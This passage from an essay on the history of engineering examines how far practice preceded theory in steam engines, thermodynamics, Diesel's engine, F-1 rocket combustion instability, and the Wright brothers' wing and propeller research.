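Smelters gained nothing at first from Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Stahl thought charcoal gave the ore phlogiston and Lavoisier thought it removed oxygen, but on either view the smelter should heat the ore with plenty of charcoal. Believers in either theory would also have advised lamp-makers to give the flame more air. The Swiss inventor Ami Argand did this in the 1780s with a hollow wick and a glass chimney, which drew air past both sides of the flame and made his oil lamp much brighter.

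Gunpowder-makers had settled on roughly three parts saltpetre to one part charcoal and sulphur combined. They did so long before Lavoisier could explain that their powder burned without air because saltpetre supplies its own oxygen. He became one of the directors of the French gunpowder administration in 1775, and French powder improved a great deal under him. But most of the improvement came from purer saltpetre, a better supply of it and stricter supervision, none of which required the new chemistry.

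The new chemistry did suggest other ingredients for gunpowder. In 1788 Lavoisier and Claude-Louis Berthollet tried replacing saltpetre with potassium chlorate, a salt that gives up its oxygen more readily. The mixture exploded during a trial at Essonnes and killed two people. They had good theoretical reasons to expect a stronger powder, but no experience of how it would behave in a mill.

The larger benefits came later, once engineers could calculate how much oxygen a fuel needs. Burning 12 kilograms of carbon completely takes 32 kilograms of oxygen, and air is about 23 per cent oxygen by weight. A furnace designer can therefore work out, before building anything, that each kilogram of carbon needs about 11.5 kilograms of air.

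Steel is a more striking case. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could make it by blowing air through molten iron, which burns out the carbon and keeps the metal hot without extra fuel. The firms that bought licences got brittle steel because their iron contained more phosphorus than Bessemer's, which happened to contain little. In the 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a police-court clerk who had studied chemistry in the evenings, and his cousin Percy Gilchrist solved the problem by lining the vessel with alkaline bricks and adding lime. They did this because phosphorus burns to an acidic oxide, and the phosphorus returns to the iron unless the oxide reacts with something alkaline. A steelmaker who adjusted only the blast and the temperature would have had no reason to change the bricks.

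### Newcomen's engine and the weight of the air

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. A piston hangs from one end of a large rocking beam, and the pump rods hang from the other. The weight of the rods pulls the piston up while steam at barely above atmospheric pressure fills the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water then condenses the steam, which leaves a partial vacuum, and the air above pushes the piston down and lifts the rods.

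Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, works out the engine's power from a contemporary description. The engine made 12 strokes a minute, each raising 10 gallons of water 51 yards, which comes to about 4.6 horsepower. The piston was 21 inches across, so with a perfect vacuum beneath it, the air would have pushed it down with about 2.3 tonnes of force.

The historian of science H. Floris Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, objects to calling Newcomen's engine a triumph of craft without science. The idea that air has weight and can do work against a vacuum was new and ran against common sense. It began when Galileo considered why suction pumps can't raise water more than about 10 metres. His followers experimented with columns of mercury, Blaise Pascal confirmed that air pressure held the mercury up, and Otto von Guericke demonstrated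 its force in public. Christiaan Huygens sketched an engine that would use gunpowder to create a vacuum, his assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam, and Newcomen's engine came next.

Medieval organ builders made good use of overtones, which nobody identified until the seventeenth century. Cohen therefore asks of any device whether its maker consciously used the principle behind it, and whether he had to. The organ builders didn't have to, because they could cut and arrange pipes until the sound was right. But Cohen's "mind boggles" at the thought of someone arriving at a boiler, cylinder, piston and regular condensation by trial and error, without knowing about air pressure. He concedes that the limitation may be his own, but thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who disagrees.

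It is hard to say how much Newcomen knew. Desaguliers, whose textbook reprinted Beighton's table of engine sizes, wrote that Newcomen and his partner weren't philosophers enough to understand why their engine worked, and that they had succeeded partly by luck. He may have been right about the details. But a cylinder open to the air at the top makes sense only to someone who expects the air to push, and by 1712 that idea had been circulating for half a century. Newcomen could do without the mathematics of air pressure, but he needed the causal understanding that scientists had supplied.

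Cohen doesn't think the science was enough, either. He finds that seventeenth-century scientists failed at nearly all their practical projects, mostly because they underestimated how messy real conditions are. Papin had the right principle by 1690 but, as Carr notes, couldn't find a workshop to make large cylinders. He also boiled the water inside the cylinder. Newcomen added a separate boiler, a valve to let out trapped air, and a mechanism that worked the valves automatically.

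### Smeaton's tests and Watt's condenser

Engineers came to compare pumping engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton collected figures for fifteen engines around Newcastle. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives their average duty as 5.59 million, with a range of 3.22 to 7.44 million. The best engine did more than twice as well as the worst, so owners could evidently save a lot of coal without a new invention.

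Smeaton was disappointed with an engine he had built for London's water supply in 1767 (Masterton 2024, *Smeaton vs Watt*), so he spent much of 1770 to 1772 on experiments, changing one feature at a time while keeping the others constant. The engine he then designed for Long Benton colliery had a duty of 9.1 million (Grace's Guide, *Long Benton Colliery*), against 4.6 million for the engine it replaced. Carr gives the new engine 9.45 million. Smeaton had roughly doubled the performance by using the regularities he had measured and improving the workmanship, without any new theory of heat.

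James Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow University, had by then found a different way to save coal. In the winter of 1763–64 he was repairing a small model of a Newcomen engine, and noticed that it used steam faster than its boiler could make it. He measured the steam used in each stroke and found it was several times the volume of the cylinder. Most of the steam was condensing on metal that the last jet of cold water had chilled. The cylinder needed to be hot to save steam but cold to make a vacuum. In 1765 he thought of letting the steam rush into a separate vessel and condense there, so the vessel could stay cold and the cylinder hot.

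Smeaton could have tested every combination of bore, stroke and cold-water jet without arriving at Watt's separate condenser, because Newcomen's engine had no such part. Pole reports that Smeaton tested Watt's engines against his own and found that they did twice the duty of his improved atmospheric engine.

The table gives the duty of each type in millions. The percentages are the share of the coal's energy that went into raising water, using Carr's assumptions about the coal. They are approximate because the bushel and the quality of coal varied.

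| Engine | Duty | Efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Newcomen engines, average, 1769 | 5.59 | 0.8% | Carr |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1774 | 9.45 | 1.4% | Carr |
| One Watt engine in Cornwall, 1792 | 33.0 | 4.7% | Carr |
| Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall, average, 1793 | 19.57 | 2.8% | Pole |

Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton based their income on such measurements. They charged mine owners a share of the coal saved, compared with a standard of about 7.04 million that a committee had measured on two older engines in 1778. Mine owners later complained that the standard left out Smeaton's improvements, which according to Pole had been worth another 40 or 50 per cent.

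Historians disagree about how much Watt owed to Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow who had discovered latent heat. This is the heat that water absorbs as it boils, without getting hotter, and that steam releases when it condenses. Watt came across the effect when he found that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling, and Black explained it to him. Their friend John Robison presented the condenser as a product of Black's theory. Watt denied this in old age, though he said that Black's conversation and way of doing experiments had helped him a great deal. Cohen sides with Watt and thinks he discovered the science he needed for himself.

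Watt's denial is believable. Latent heat explains why condensing steam takes so much cold water, but Watt could find the waste in the cylinder just by measuring how much steam went in. But he shared Black's habit of treating heat as a measurable quantity, and without it he might have seen only that the model ran badly.

### Carnot's limit

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that although steam engines worked well, their theory was "very little understood" and attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he asked whether there was any limit to the work heat could do, and whether some other substance might do better than steam.

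Carnot thought heat was a substance called caloric, which an engine doesn't use up. He thought caloric did work as it passed from the hot furnace to the cold condenser, much as water does when it falls past a mill wheel. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* points out that earlier students of water power, such as Antoine de Parcieux, had also begun by asking what a perfectly reversible machine would be like.

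A reversible engine is one that can run backwards, using work to carry the caloric from the condenser back to the furnace. Suppose such an engine produces 10 units of work from a certain amount of caloric, and another engine produces 12 from the same amount. Ten of those 12 units could run the reversible engine backwards and return all the caloric to the furnace, leaving 2 units of work. Repeating this would produce unlimited work without using any more fuel. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can produce more work from the same amount of caloric than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whether it uses steam, air or alcohol vapour.

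The premise about caloric is false. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work can turn into heat at a fixed rate, and physicists came to accept that an engine really does convert some of its heat into work. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument. Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from the furnace, turns 16 into work and passes 84 to the condenser, while a better engine gets the same 16 units of work from only 80 units of heat and passes on 64. If the better engine drives the reversible one backwards, the furnace gains 20 units of heat, the condenser loses 20, and no work goes in or out. Heat would be flowing from cold to hot by itself, which Clausius took to be impossible. Carnot's conclusion therefore survives without caloric. In its modern form, it is

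efficiency ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

where Th and Tc are the temperatures at which the engine takes in and gives out heat, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). For steam at 373 K, the boiling point of water, and a condensing temperature of 313 K, or 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent.

A Newcomen engine turned roughly 1 per cent of its heat into work. The comparison is a little unfair, because that figure also includes heat lost up the chimney and work lost in the pump, but the gap is still large. This gap helps to explain how Smeaton and Watt got so far without Carnot's theory. Their engines wasted most of the work that even low-pressure steam could have given, so they could improve them several times over by finding and reducing the waste. The low efficiency also explains why Carnot's mistake mattered so little in practice. When an engine turns only one part in a hundred of its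 heat into work, almost all the heat reaches the condenser, as he assumed.

The formula also shows why an engine gains from hotter steam, which means steam at higher pressure. At ten times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 453 K and the limit rises to 31 per cent. But engineers in Cornwall found the advantage of high pressure before they could have learned it from theory. Coal was expensive there, and from 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly report on the design and duty of each pumping engine. Nuvolari describes in *Data for engineering design* how engineers used the reports to find the best designs and copy them. They came to use high-pressure steam "expansively", letting a little into the cylinder and then shutting the valve, so that the steam pushed the piston the rest of the way as it expanded. Performance rose quickly until about 1846 and then levelled off.

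Engineers elsewhere found the Cornish figures hard to believe. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory to argue to the Institution of Civil Engineers that a duty more than twice that of the best Watt engine was beyond the limits set by nature. The reported figures were accurate, and Palmer was wrong to trust his theory over the measurements. But the caloric theory alone didn't lead to his mistake, since Carnot had used it to explain why high-pressure engines should perform better.

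Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, give the usual account, in which physicists developed thermodynamics to optimise an engine that already existed. This is right about the theory of heat. Engine builders before thermodynamics could not say how much work a given amount of heat can yield, or why there is a limit. They did have some science, since Newcomen relied on discoveries about air pressure and Watt on careful measurements of steam. A claim that the steam engine shows practice coming before theory therefore needs to specify which theory.

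### Diesel's departure from Carnot

Rudolf Diesel started from thermodynamics. As a student in Munich in the late 1870s, he learned that even good steam engines turned no more than about a tenth of their fuel's heat into work, far less than Carnot's limit allows for heat supplied at the temperature of a flame. He set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's ideal cycle as closely as possible.

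Diesel's 1892 patent and a book he published the next year describe the plan. The piston would compress air to as much as 250 atmospheres, heating it to about 800 °C. Fuel would then enter so gradually that the burning gas did work as fast as it received heat, so its temperature would stay the same. With heat going in at 1,073 K and out at 293 K, Carnot's formula gives an efficiency of 73 per cent.

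Such an engine would have been nearly useless in a workshop despite its high theoretical efficiency, because compressing the next charge of air uses most of the work the piston gets from the expanding gas. Suppose expansion yields 100 units of work and compression takes 90, leaving 10. If friction wastes 5 per cent of each, it uses up 9.5 units, leaving only 0.5 to drive a machine. If compression takes only 50, friction wastes 7.5 and leaves 42.5. An engineer may therefore do better with a cycle whose ideal efficiency is lower.

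Diesel realised this in 1893. He let the gas get much hotter as the fuel burned instead of keeping its temperature constant, and reduced the compression to between 30 and 40 atmospheres, which still made the air hot enough to ignite the fuel. He then spent years in Augsburg getting the fuel to enter and burn properly. The first test engine never ran under its own power. When Moritz Schröter, a professor in Munich, tested a later one in 1897, it turned about 26 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful work, far more than any steam engine of the time.

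Critics complained, with some justification, that this was no longer the engine Diesel had patented. But he had learned from Carnot's theory that a large improvement was possible and that high compression was the way to look for it. The theory does not cover friction or fuel injection, so he had to learn about those by building engines.

### Two thousand tests of the F-1

The F-1 rocket engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, and five of them lifted the Saturn V rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Early versions tended to destroy themselves because the pressure in the combustion chamber would begin to oscillate. The oscillation disturbed the burning, and the uneven burning strengthened the oscillation.

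Lord Rayleigh had stated the general condition for this in 1878. Heat strengthens a pressure wave if it arrives when the pressure is high, and weakens it if it arrives when the pressure is low. If the pressure varies as P cos ωt and the heat release as Q cos(ωt − φ), where φ is the delay between them, the average of their product over a cycle is

½PQ cos φ

The burning adds energy to the wave when the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle. The wave grows if this energy exceeds what it loses in other ways.

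Using the condition to design an engine is much harder than stating it. The main wave in the F-1 spun around the chamber about 500 times a second, so a quarter of a cycle lasted half a millisecond. To predict whether an engine would be stable, engineers would have had to know how long the sprays would take to break into droplets, evaporate, mix and burn as a pressure wave passed through them, to within a fraction of that half millisecond. Nobody could calculate this in the 1960s.

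*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes how engineers tried to stop unstable combustion in the F-1 rocket engine. In 44 tests between January 1959 and May 1960, violent pressure oscillations started spontaneously 20 times, with swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber. After further failures, a programme called Project First began in October 1962. By September 1966 it had carried out about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. The engineers tried fourteen patterns of holes in the injector, which sprays propellants into the chamber, and fifteen layouts of baffles, low walls that divide the injector's face into compartments.

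The engineers set off a small explosive charge inside the running engine to start an oscillation, rather than waiting for one to start by chance, and measured how quickly it died away. The charge briefly raised the pressure to roughly double its normal value. With injectors that had no baffles, the oscillation never died away by itself. Larger fuel holes also helped because they made bigger droplets, which burned farther from the injector face, where the burning strengthened the oscillation less.

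This was more systematic than blind trial and error. Over 90 per cent of the Project First tests were on one promising family of designs, and the engineers used smaller research engines, one with transparent walls, to help interpret the results. They learned a good deal about cause and effect, such as which holes to enlarge and where to put the baffles. They also tested the final design at thrusts from about 20 per cent below to 20 per cent above its rated value. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets between 1967 and 1973 without any combustion instability.

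Twenty years after the last of those flights, Oefelein and Yang wrote that engineers still lacked knowledge of the fundamental mechanisms. They considered the records of the full-scale tests the largest and most reliable source of information for anyone designing a better engine.

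## Designing aircraft from measurements before a theory of lift

The engineers who tested the F-1 knew the general condition for a stable engine but couldn't calculate a design from it. Wilbur and Orville Wright, by contrast, had an equation that gave a wing's lift in pounds, although nobody had an accepted explanation of why wings lift. The equation gave the wrong answer for their first two gliders, so they had to correct it by measurement.

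### The missing pounds

The Wrights owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and learned the equation from technical papers that the Smithsonian Institution sent them. NASA gives it as

lift = k × V² × A × c

Here V is the wind speed in miles per hour and A is the wing area in square feet. The pressure coefficient k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient c is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. It depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which the wing meets the air.

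The Wrights took c from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made some 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896. For k they used 0.005, which engineers called Smeaton's coefficient. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, others had derived it from John Smeaton's 1759 paper on windmills and water wheels.

Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, described what happened when the brothers relied on these numbers. Their 1901 glider had an area of 308 square feet, and Lilienthal's table gave a lift coefficient of 0.545 at an angle of 3°. In a wind of 17 miles per hour the equation predicts

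0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The brothers had calculated that their glider would lift 240 pounds, the combined weight of the machine and its pilot, so they planned to fly it like a kite with one of them on board and practise for hours at a time. But at the angle and wind speed they had assumed, it couldn't even hold up its own 100 pounds. Wilbur put the lift at about 80 pounds, scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

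The brothers came to suspect the pressure coefficient. Other experimenters had published values from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the brothers' own kite and glider measurements fitted 0.0033 much better. The modern value is 0.00326. With their correction, the equation gives

0.0033 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 160 pounds

This removes only about half of the shortfall. The brothers' first indoor tests also led Wilbur to think that 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent too high for a wing like theirs. Lowering it accordingly reduces the expected lift to about 107 pounds. He suspected that mounting one wing above the other reduced the lift slightly further.

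A century later, Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues tested a full-size copy in *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider Using Full Scale Wind Tunnel* (2002). Their lift measurements imply that it would have raised only about 40 pounds at 3° in a 17-mile-per-hour wind. They estimated that it needed a wind of at least 20 miles per hour to carry a pilot at any angle. The copy had the flatter wings the Wrights adopted partway through the summer, so the test isn't an exact check on Wilbur's figure, but it leaves little doubt that the shortfall was real.

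Lilienthal's table was wrong for the glider mainly because he had measured a different kind of wing. His test surfaces were about six and a half times as long as their average width, and tapered to a point at each end. The Wrights' wings were 22 feet long and about 6.5 feet from front to back, which gave a ratio of length to width, or aspect ratio, of only 3.4. Short, broad wings lift less for their area, and the Wrights had not allowed for this. They had also bent their wings to a different curve. *A Review of the 2022 Smithsonian book "Flight"*, on *Truth in Aviation History*, a blog that is very critical of the Wrights, quotes Wilbur's later admission that a table for one aspect ratio and curve is "worthless" for another. The brothers had applied good measurements outside the range that had been tested, like the manufacturers who scaled up Appert's method to bigger tins.

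Some writers also blame Smeaton's coefficient, k, for errors in Lilienthal's table. Engler, in *The Story of the Wright Brothers Wind Tunnel*, says that Lilienthal used k to work out his lift coefficients, so an error in k would have made the table wrong too. The Truth in Aviation History blog replies that he simply compared the force on a wing with the force on a plate. Even if Engler were right, this wouldn't explain the missing lift. If Lilienthal had divided his measured forces by a k that was too large, the Wrights would have undone the error by multiplying by the same k.

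### A bicycle wheel and a balance

To find out whether the table was at fault, the brothers needed a test that didn't depend on k. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1901), a letter of 6 October to the engineer who had arranged the lecture, describes the test they used. They laid a bicycle wheel on its side and fixed a curved model wing, 8 by 18 inches, and a flat plate, 8 by 12 inches, upright on its rim. The plate faced the wind, so the pressure on it pushed the wheel one way while the wing's lift pushed it the other. Since natural wind was too gusty, they mounted the wheel on the front of a bicycle and rode through nearly still air.

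The plate had two-thirds of the wing's area, so the two would balance when the wing's lift coefficient was about 0.67. According to Lilienthal's table, this should have happened at 5°, but it happened at 18°. Wilbur told Chanute he was "absolutely certain" that the table was seriously wrong. But the model wing was only a little more than twice as long as it was wide, so the test had the same flaw as the glider.

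The brothers then built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end and a window in the top, and made a more precise instrument to go inside it from old hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. NASA's *Lift Balance* describes two sets of arms of equal length that swung on the same upright rods. The upper arms carried a small steel wing, standing on edge so that its lift pushed sideways. The lower arms carried flat strips facing the wind. The lift swung both sets of arms to one side, and the pressure on the strips tended to push them back.

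The wing's drag would have confused the reading, so one of the brothers turned the upper arms until they lay parallel to the wind. The drag then pulled straight along them and couldn't turn them. The lower arms stayed at an angle a, which a pointer showed on a dial. With arms of length d, the lift L turned the rods with a strength of L × d, and the force D on the strips turned them back with a strength of D × d × sin a. When the arms came to rest these were equal, so

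sin a = L / D

Both forces depend on k and on the square of the wind speed. For a wing of area Aw and strips of area As, whose coefficient is 1 by definition,

sin a = (k × V² × Aw × c) / (k × V² × As)

The unknown k cancels, and so does the wind speed, which leaves

c = sin a × As / Aw

With 8 square inches of strips, a wing of 6 square inches and a reading of 30°, the lift coefficient c is 0.5 × 8/6, or about 0.67. The brothers could find c without settling the argument about k, and it didn't matter if the fan ran unevenly. With reliable values of c, they could then use their glider measurements to find k separately.

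By 16 October Wilbur had changed his mind about Lilienthal. In a second letter, also headed *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), he wrote that Lilienthal was "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had supposed. He also reported that square plates lifted nearly twice as much at small angles when the brothers fitted walls at the ends to stop the wind from slipping off. They had found a cause of lost lift, and a designer could reduce the loss by making wings longer and narrower.

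The Wrights tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, according to NPS History. After quick trials, they chose a few dozen models for careful tests in which, according to NASA, they changed one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* says they found that a wing performed better with the highest point of its curve about a quarter of the way back than in the middle, where Lilienthal had put it.

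The Wright brothers' 1902 glider had almost the same wing area as their 1901 glider, but its wings were 32 feet long and 5 feet wide, nearly doubling the aspect ratio. None of the models they had tested had exactly the curve they chose, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Winging it?* notes that they never recorded why they chose it. Their measurements had evidently given them a good enough sense of the trends to design a wing they hadn't tested. That autumn they made hundreds of glides, the longest more than 600 feet.

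### Balancing the machine

In the Chicago lecture, Wilbur treated wings and engines as largely solved problems and balance as the one that remained. The 1901 glider also had trouble with balance, and the brothers again found the cause by experiment.

Lift acts on a wing as if at a single point, the centre of pressure. The nose rises if that point is ahead of the centre of gravity and drops if it is behind. The Wrights had assumed that the centre of pressure moves steadily forward as the wing's angle to the wind decreases. While they were building the new glider, two of their helpers suggested that on strongly curved wings it turns back at small angles, but the brothers thought they had guarded against this. When the glider kept diving or rearing up, they doubted for several days that this was the cause. Then they took off the upper wing and flew it as a kite. In light winds it flew at a steep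 angle and pulled up on its front cord. In stronger winds the pull disappeared, and in still stronger winds the wing pulled down, because the centre of pressure had moved behind the centre of gravity. The brothers flattened the curve of the wings with extra wires, and the glider became easy to control.

Turning was harder. The pilot banked the glider by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a larger angle and rose. But in 1901 the glider sometimes began a turn and then swung round the other way. Kochersberger and colleagues found in tests of the copy that this happened because the side with more lift also has more drag, which pulls the nose towards that side. Fixed fins at the tail didn't cure this in 1902, but a movable rudder did. According to Kochersberger and colleagues, nobody had identified the effect at the time, and the brothers arrived at the rudder by observation and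 intuition.

By the end of 1902 the Wrights had equations, accurate tables and a great deal of causal understanding. They could predict how changing a wing's length would affect its lift and whether its curve would make the glider pitch, but they could not have derived any of the lift coefficients from the properties of air. They used the same data to design the propellers of the powered aeroplane they flew in December 1903, treating them as wings that travel in a circle.

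### Circulation

*Why airplanes fly* (2013), an essay in the journal Metascience, says that no scientific theory could explain the flight of 1903, because existing fluid theories predicted either no lift or far too little. The simplest treated air as an ideal fluid, which has no friction. Eighteenth-century mathematicians had worked out how such a fluid flows around an object, and in the usual solution the forces on a wing in a steady stream cancel out.

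Lord Rayleigh had another theory, in which a pocket of dead air forms behind a tilted plate. This theory predicts lift, but at a tilt of 5° less than a quarter of what the later, more successful theory predicts.

That later theory depends on circulation. Imagine a closed loop around the cross-section of a wing. Multiply the length of each short stretch of the loop by the speed of the air along it, count air moving the opposite way round as negative, and add up the results. In a uniform wind the total is zero. Now suppose a wing 1.5 metres from front to back meets air at 10 metres per second, and the air speeds up to an average of 11 above the wing and slows to 9 below it. The circulation is roughly

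11 × 1.5 − 9 × 1.5 = 3 square metres per second

No air actually travels round and round the wing. The flow is a straight stream with a circling motion added to it, which helps the stream above and opposes it below. The theory states that

lift per unit of span = density × speed × circulation

Air near the ground has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so each metre of this wing produces 1.2 × 10 × 3 = 36 newtons of lift, enough to hold up about 3.7 kilograms.

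The formula is useful only to someone who can work out the circulation beforehand. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowsky in Russia found a way to do this in the first decade of the twentieth century. An ideal fluid can flow round a wing with any amount of circulation, but real air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly, and only one value allows that. At any other value, the air would have to turn round the edge at enormous speed. For a thin flat wing of unlimited length, the correct value gives a lift coefficient, in the modern form, of 2π times the sine of the wing's angle to the wind, or about 0.55 at 5°. Kutta also calculated the lift of a curved plate like Lilienthal's and showed that it should produce lift even when level with the wind, as Lilienthal had found.

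The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed a circulation theory in the 1890s, and Kutta first published his results in 1902, but there was still no accepted theory of lift when the Wrights flew. They didn't use either man's work.

### Why long, narrow wings do better

At the tips of a real wing, air escapes from the high pressure below to the low pressure above. Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues at Göttingen turned this into a theory of the whole wing, which he completed during the First World War. The escaping air leaves a whirl trailing behind each tip, and between the two whirls the air sinks. This sinking reduces the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the wing loses lift. It also tilts the lift slightly backwards, which adds drag. A longer wing spreads its lift over more air and pushes that air down more gently.

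For a wing that spreads its lift in the best way, Prandtl's theory gives the extra drag as

drag ÷ lift = lift coefficient ÷ (π × aspect ratio)

If we treat the Wright gliders as single wings flying slowly with a lift coefficient of 0.8, the 1901 glider, with an aspect ratio of 3.4, would produce about 18 pounds of induced drag (the drag that comes from generating lift) while holding up 240 pounds. The 1902 glider, with an aspect ratio of 6.4, would produce less than 10 pounds with the same load.

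A designer could now convert measurements from one wing to another. The same theory gives the lift of a thin wing as a fraction of what it would be if the wing had no ends:

1 ÷ (1 + 2 ÷ aspect ratio)

The fraction is about 0.76 for Lilienthal's test surfaces and 0.63 for the 1901 glider. Correcting his table for this difference lowers the 160 pounds to about 132. Aspect ratio therefore accounts for some of the lift still missing after the Wrights corrected k, and the double wing and the different curve must account for the rest. The brothers needed months of testing to learn these effects, which a later designer could estimate in a few minutes.

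At Göttingen, Prandtl's group tested wings ranging from square to seven times as long as they were wide. When they used the theory to convert all the results to the same aspect ratio, the curves for the different wings nearly coincided. A laboratory could therefore test a wing section once and publish figures that anybody could apply to wings of other proportions. Before building a model, designers could also estimate how much engine power a few more feet of span would save and weigh that against the heavier structure, or calculate how much the two wings of a biplane would disturb each other. Computers, including those in flight simulators, now run methods descended from these.

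Circulation theory doesn't give the friction between the air and the wing, or the angle at which a wing stalls, when the air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift disappears. Prandtl had made a start on friction in 1904, when he proposed that it matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, now known as the boundary layer. Outside that layer, air behaves almost like an ideal fluid, an imaginary fluid without friction, which is why calculations that assume one can give good answers for a real wing.

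### Why British experts resisted

British mathematicians worked on the same problem and for years rejected the theory that solved it. *The enigma of the aerofoil*, by the sociologist David Bloor, examines this dispute from 1909 to 1930. A review of the book in the pilots' magazine *Flying* summarizes his account.

The leading British experts had trained as mathematicians at Cambridge, and their main objection to the circulation theory of lift was legitimate. The theory used the mathematics of ideal fluids, in which a fluid that starts without circulation can never acquire any, yet it assumed that circulation was present. The British thought a proper explanation had to start from the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid with friction, which nobody could solve for a wing. They also wanted a theory that covered every angle of attack, including those at which the wing stalls.

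Prandtl and his colleagues came from the German technical colleges, where engineers expected mathematics to be useful and tolerated approximations. They concentrated on the small angles at which aeroplanes normally fly. Social standing may have mattered as well, since Lanchester had studied at a technical school and the Cambridge men didn't take him very seriously. The war kept German publications out of Britain until after 1918. In 1925 Richard Southwell, one of the British theorists, still told the Royal Aeronautical Society that they had "next to no idea" why a wing lifts, although engineers at Göttingen had been calculating lift for years.

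*Why airplanes fly* points out that Bloor explains the British and German positions in the same way. He traces both to traditions that taught people what a good theory looks like, rather than attributing the British position to prejudice and the German one to evidence. This is fair to the British, who were right that the theory the Germans accepted had a gap. It is less clear that the gap justified rejecting the theory, since it predicted measurements that the British theory couldn't.

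Friction explains how a wing acquires circulation. When a wing starts to move, air briefly starts to turn round the sharp rear edge. Friction prevents it, and the air rolls up into a whirl that stays behind on the runway. The wing keeps an equal circulation in the opposite direction, so the total is still zero. Prandtl photographed these whirls in a water tank.

Very little of this affected aeroplane builders. According to Flying, manufacturers produced tens of thousands of aeroplanes during these years without worrying about why wings worked. They copied good wings, tested changes and learned from crashes. Göttingen's theory made the next improvements easier to find, much as Mokyr would expect, but designers adopted it only after aeroplanes had been used in a war and flown across the Atlantic.

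### The propellers at Stanford

Propellers were harder to design than wings because each part of the blade moves at a different speed and the propeller disturbs the air it is about to meet. Engineers could treat a blade as a row of small wings, but the results weren't accurate enough to choose the best propeller for a given aeroplane.

William Durand and Everett Lesley therefore tested 125 propellers at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. They made the propellers in families that differed in blade twist and other features of their shape (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). They also varied the air speed and the rotation speed. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who later became a historian, made these tests the central example of what he called parameter variation, which means measuring how well a device performs while systematically changing its features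 or the conditions it works in.

The number of tests can grow very quickly. Three values of one feature and two values of each of four others already make 48 propellers, which is how many Durand reported on first. If he had also needed separate tests for every size, airspeed and rate of rotation, he could never have finished. A general rule about similar shapes saved him most of that work. What matters is how far the aeroplane advances during one turn of the propeller, compared with the propeller's diameter:

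airspeed ÷ (turns per second × diameter)

For a propeller 2.5 metres across that turns 25 times a second at 45 metres per second, the airspeed divided by the product of diameter and turns per second is 0.72. A model 0.9 metres across has the same ratio in a 15-metre-per-second wind if it turns about 23 times a second, and its efficiency should be nearly the same. The rule isn't exact, so Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests*, checked models against similar propellers in flight.

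The result was a large catalogue in which a designer who knew an engine's power and the aeroplane's likely speed could look up a suitable propeller. Painter says that engineers used the data for many years. The catalogue contained no explanation of why one blade performed better than another, but designers didn't need one to choose a propeller.

The Wrights' tunnel tests and Smeaton's work on steam engines followed the same method. The engineer can vary only the features he has already thought of, a limitation Smeaton ran into. The method also needs some theory to keep the work manageable. Without the rule about similar shapes, Durand and Lesley's figures would have applied only to propellers three feet across.

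In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) uses a case from his own career to show that theories are no substitute for such tests. In 1946 Allen Puckett published calculations predicting that a triangular wing flying faster than sound would have much less drag if its thickest part, a ridge running across it, was nearer the front. Vincenti and his colleagues tested one wing with the ridge 20 per cent of the way back and another with it halfway back, at about one and a half times the speed of sound. Contrary to the prediction, the wing with the ridge nearer the front had more drag.

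To find out why, they coated the wings with a film made mostly of glycerin and ran the tunnel until part of it had dried. Rough, eddying air dries a surface faster than smooth air and also causes more friction. They dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the film was still wet. Air had flowed smoothly over about three-quarters of the wing with the ridge in the middle, but over only a quarter of the other one. The pressures that made Puckett's design look promising had also made the flow rougher. His theory left out friction, so it couldn't have predicted the extra friction this caused.

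### Explaining lift in words

People still argue about how to explain lift without equations. Starr, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a review of Bloor's book, prefers circulation theory and calls one popular explanation incorrect. According to that explanation, air travels farther over the more curved top of a wing, so it must move faster to meet the air below at the rear edge. Faster air has lower pressure, and the pressure difference holds the wing up.

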